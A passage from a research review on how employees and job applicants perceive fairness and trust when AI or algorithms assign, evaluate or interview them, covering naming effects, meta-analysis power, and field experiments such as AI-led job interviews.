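| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 2.70 | 5.96 | 5.38 | 2.69 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 2.27 | 5.56 | 4.60 | 2.52 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 2.33 | 5.73 | 4.73 | 2.80 |
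| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 5.89 | 4.86 | 2.64 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 2.36 | 5.67 | 5.14 | 2.66 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 2.33 | 5.91 | 5.28 | 2.77 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.22 | 5.62 | 4.94 | 2.61 |

When the task was evaluating work, participants rated every system as less fair and less trustworthy than the manager, but the size of the gap depended on what the system was called. The fairness gap was 2.80 points for "artificial intelligence" and 1.75 for "sophisticated statistical model". The statistical model had the highest fairness and trust ratings of any system for evaluating work but the lowest for assigning it. The name did not significantly affect ratings of procedural justice, perhaps because opposite effects on the seven questions canceled out.

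The task affected fairness ratings more than the system's name did. People rated "artificial intelligence" 2.62 points fairer at assigning work than at evaluating it, while the largest difference between two names within a task was 1.05 points. The fairness gaps for evaluating work are unusually large, at about 1.3 to 2.2 standard deviations, compared with an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues. One reason may be that this system judges a worker's tone of voice with no human involved, which few people would welcome whatever the system was called.

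For assigning work, participants rated no system reliably more or less fair than the manager, as in Lee's study. But they trusted four of the systems significantly less than the manager, all except "computer program" and "robot". Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of name could have determined whether their study supported or contradicted Lee's.

This conclusion is too strong. Both studies used the word "algorithm", but only the new one found a gap in trust, so the name cannot explain the discrepancy. Sample size might explain it, because the new gap was 0.65 points, or about 0.55 standard deviations, and Lee's groups were large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. The evidence for a difference between the names is also weak. Trust in "robot" and "artificial intelligence" differed by only 0.20 points, which is too little to distinguish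 from chance with about 45 people per group.

Moritz and colleagues found no significant difference between "AI", "algorithm" and "automation" across the studies in their meta-analysis. Both results can be right, because the effect of a name seems to depend on the task, and effects in opposite directions would largely cancel out when the meta-analysis averages over many tasks. In the experiment, participants rated an "algorithm" 0.74 points fairer than "artificial intelligence" for evaluating work, but only 0.11 points fairer for assigning it. Langer and colleagues also note that participants in a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues preferred an "AI technology" to a human for university admissions, whereas Lee's participants preferred a manager to an "algorithm" for hiring.

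The meta-analysis could also have missed a moderate effect. Suppose that about 18 of its 53 studies used each term and contributed seven effect sizes each. Given how widely the true effects vary within and between studies, the smallest difference between two terms' average correlations that it would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2 × (0.13² + 0.19² / 7) / 18) ≈ 0.14

That is about as large as the average effect of algorithms on people's reactions, and sampling error would make it larger. A researcher repeating an earlier study should therefore keep its wording, but there is little reason to think names explain most of the disagreement in the literature.

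### Few studies of real workplaces

Only three of the 53 studies in the meta-analysis were field experiments. All three appeared in 2023 or later, so there has been some progress. The small share doesn't show whether researchers ignored the review's warning, because some of the 53 studies predate the review.

Their results differ. *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (2023) reports an experiment with 2,000 people in which a public organization looked for suitable candidates and approached them about a job. Candidates were significantly less interested in an offer if they learned that the organization used AI.

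*Building trust in automatic video interviews using various AI interfaces* (2023) reports that, among 152 real applicants who recorded their interview answers on video, those in the AI condition had more cognitive trust (trust based on judged competence and reliability) than those without AI. When the AI was also transparent and had a tangible interface, both cognitive and emotional trust were higher. This supports the review's claim that system design matters, although 152 people is a small sample for comparing several interfaces.

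The third study, Dutta and Mishra's *Artificial intelligence-based virtual assistant and employee engagement* (2025), followed employees for over ten months. Using an AI assistant was associated with greater engagement at work, partly because employees who used it saw more fairness. But the abstract does not mention random assignment, so employees who were already more engaged may have used the assistant more. Talking with an AI assistant is also very different from being rejected by a program.

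These three studies differ too much to show whether field experiments give systematically different results from vignettes. Results also vary by country. Moritz and colleagues found that the effect of algorithms on people's views of the employer differed between India, Germany and the United States. In the earlier review by Moritz, reactions varied by cultural cluster but not by participants' average age or the share of women. These differences could arise because researchers in one country may prefer certain tasks or methods, rather than from culture, but they are still a reason not to assume that answers from British or American online panels hold elsewhere.

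### Learning that an AI is involved

Some field experiments keep the main strength of a vignette by changing only one piece of information about a real job. In *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) emailed 4,534 students at an American university about short-term paid projects. The emails presented each project as a recommendation from an algorithm or from the employer, or gave no source. Both descriptions were true, because employers had chosen keywords that the platform then matched to LinkedIn profiles.

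Mentioning the algorithm lowered the share of students who clicked on the link by 2.3 percentage points; the overall click rate was 8.2%. Mentioning the employer made almost no difference. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, which appears to report the same experiment with slightly more people, finds that participation was about a quarter lower when job seekers learned about the AI.

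As in the vignettes, people reacted worse to an algorithm on average, but the reason may be different. Students may have clicked less because they disliked the algorithm, or because they assumed it had contacted many more candidates, which would lower their own chances. Students who assumed this might still consider the algorithm fair. The reason matters because a dislike of AI may fade as people get used to it, while the fear of more competition will last as long as it is justified.

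Bana and Boudreau suggest that dislike plays a part. They point to the stronger reaction among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, whose click rate fell by 4.8 points. This is weak evidence, because the difference from other students was not statistically significant.

The prospect of being evaluated by AI does not deter all job seekers. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, describes an experiment by Avery and colleagues that used a real opening for a web designer. They told some job seekers that AI software would evaluate their application and others that a hiring team would. Telling job seekers that AI would evaluate them increased the number of highly qualified women who applied.

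An online experiment suggests the opposite. In Rau and Rilke's *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), participants prepared applications and decided whether to submit them for evaluation by a human, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or one of two combinations of both. Evaluation by the model lowered application rates, especially among women, even when a human was also involved.

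The difference may come from the setting or the format. Rau and Rilke's participants decided under all four arrangements, which encourages them to compare the arrangements, while a job seeker usually knows only how one employer evaluates applications. Their result also conflicts with the small average effect of augmentation in the meta-analysis. People may accept a decision that a human made with an AI's help and still prefer not to enter a competition that involves an AI.

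### After an interview with an AI

The largest field experiment tested what happens when applicants actually deal with an AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports 70,884 applications, of which the researchers randomized 67,056. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, a voice AI interviewed others, and a third group could choose between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

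The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. The researchers found that these interviews were more structured and consistent, which was associated with more information relevant to hiring. Offers reflect how recruiters responded, but the 2025 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also covers applicants. They accepted offers at a similar rate after both kinds of interview and gave similar ratings to the interview and the recruiter.

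The AI interview also increased the number of applicants who started work by 18% and the number still there after 30 days by 17%. New employees were therefore about as likely to stay 30 days with the AI interview as without it (1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99). If the AI interview made new employees resentful, that did not make noticeably more of them leave in the first month.

The experiment is a case of augmentation, since the AI asked the questions and a human made the decision. The meta-analysis found only a small average gap for augmentation, so similar ratings are roughly what we would expect, and they don't necessarily contradict the vignettes. The experiment does not show how the applicants would have reacted if the AI had also rejected them.

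Nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice of interviewer chose the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A human would make the hiring decision either way, so this result may conflict less than it seems to with the conjoint experiment, in which job seekers strongly preferred systems with human involvement. The AI also let applicants book an interview sooner. In Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, Jabarian mentions speed and fear of bias as possible reasons for the choice. A conjoint experiment that offers no earlier appointment cannot measure how many people would give up a human interviewer to get one.

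Applicants found the AI significantly less natural, and some refused to talk to it. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews. The study covers only one firm and one type of job. The 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* discloses that Jabarian later became an unpaid adviser to the firm.

People who refuse to use a system or leave early may never rate it. In recruitment experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Many of the others may have objected to the length rather than the AI, since the comparison group had no such interview. Either way, a survey of those who finished would leave out most of the people invited. Vignette studies can include people who would drop out in reality, because participants have no application to abandon.

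The field experiments suggest that people often react badly to the news that an employer uses AI but may not mind it much once they have dealt with it. But the studies also differ in country, job and the role of the AI. Researchers could test this idea by separately varying whether a job advertisement mentions AI and whether applicants then deal with it.

### Working under automated rules

Fairness ratings can also miss a change in how people work. Strobel, at Hamburg University of Technology, ran an online experiment in which participants acted as workers or managers. In one arrangement, the manager saw a worker's performance and then decided whether to give a bonus. In the other, the manager set a threshold in advance and an algorithm applied it. Workers chose a performance level instead of doing an actual task. This method is common in economics and removes differences in skill and tiredness.

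Workers chose a significantly lower level of performance under the automated process, whether the manager or chance had selected that process. Yet they rated the two processes as equally fair and trustworthy. A researcher who collected only these ratings would have concluded that automation made no difference.

Strobel links the drop to the workers expecting a different minimum performance for the bonus when the process was automated. This may have little to do with a dislike of algorithms, because the automated process also fixed the threshold in advance. A manager who promised to stick to a fixed target might get the same response. The experiment therefore shows that people can work differently under two processes they consider equally fair, but not that software alone causes the difference.

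Another experiment that measured behavior fits the vignettes better. Strobel describes a laboratory study by Corgnet in which either a human or an algorithm dismissed one of two workers. Workers tended to react more negatively to dismissal by a human, although this depended on the task. This resembles Choi and Chao's finding that people who lose a dispute consider an AI fairer than a manager. Workers who kept their place generally performed better when a human had chosen them, but the difference was not significant for most tasks.

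All these experiments were short, whereas employees can learn a system's rules over months and change what they do. This is especially relevant to gig workers, who take short jobs through an app and may deal with its software every day. *The duality of algorithmic management* (Meijerink, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic management" for the personnel tasks that algorithms carry out or support. The Shipt workers who pooled their pay records could check such a system against thousands of real payments, which people reading a single scenario cannot do.

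Employees in ordinary companies adapt too. *Exploring the Agency of Algorithmic Technology in Talent Management Decision‐Making* examines software that helps companies decide which employees to develop and promote. Some employees endorsed the technology, some conformed to it and others undermined it. Those who conformed sometimes adjusted their behavior strategically to match the algorithm's output. An employee could do this while thinking the system unfair, so compliance, like a job application, is not a reliable sign of approval.

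Applicants have the same incentive to adapt. *Better Together* cites research in which 78% of job seekers said they had considered overstating their skills. A human interviewer is not a reliable safeguard, because people have limited success in detecting such deception, according to Suen and Hung (2025) in *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* notes that the way candidates manage the impression they make can improve or impair the validity of a selection method. Once applicants work out what a system rewards, its scores may therefore predict their job performance less well.
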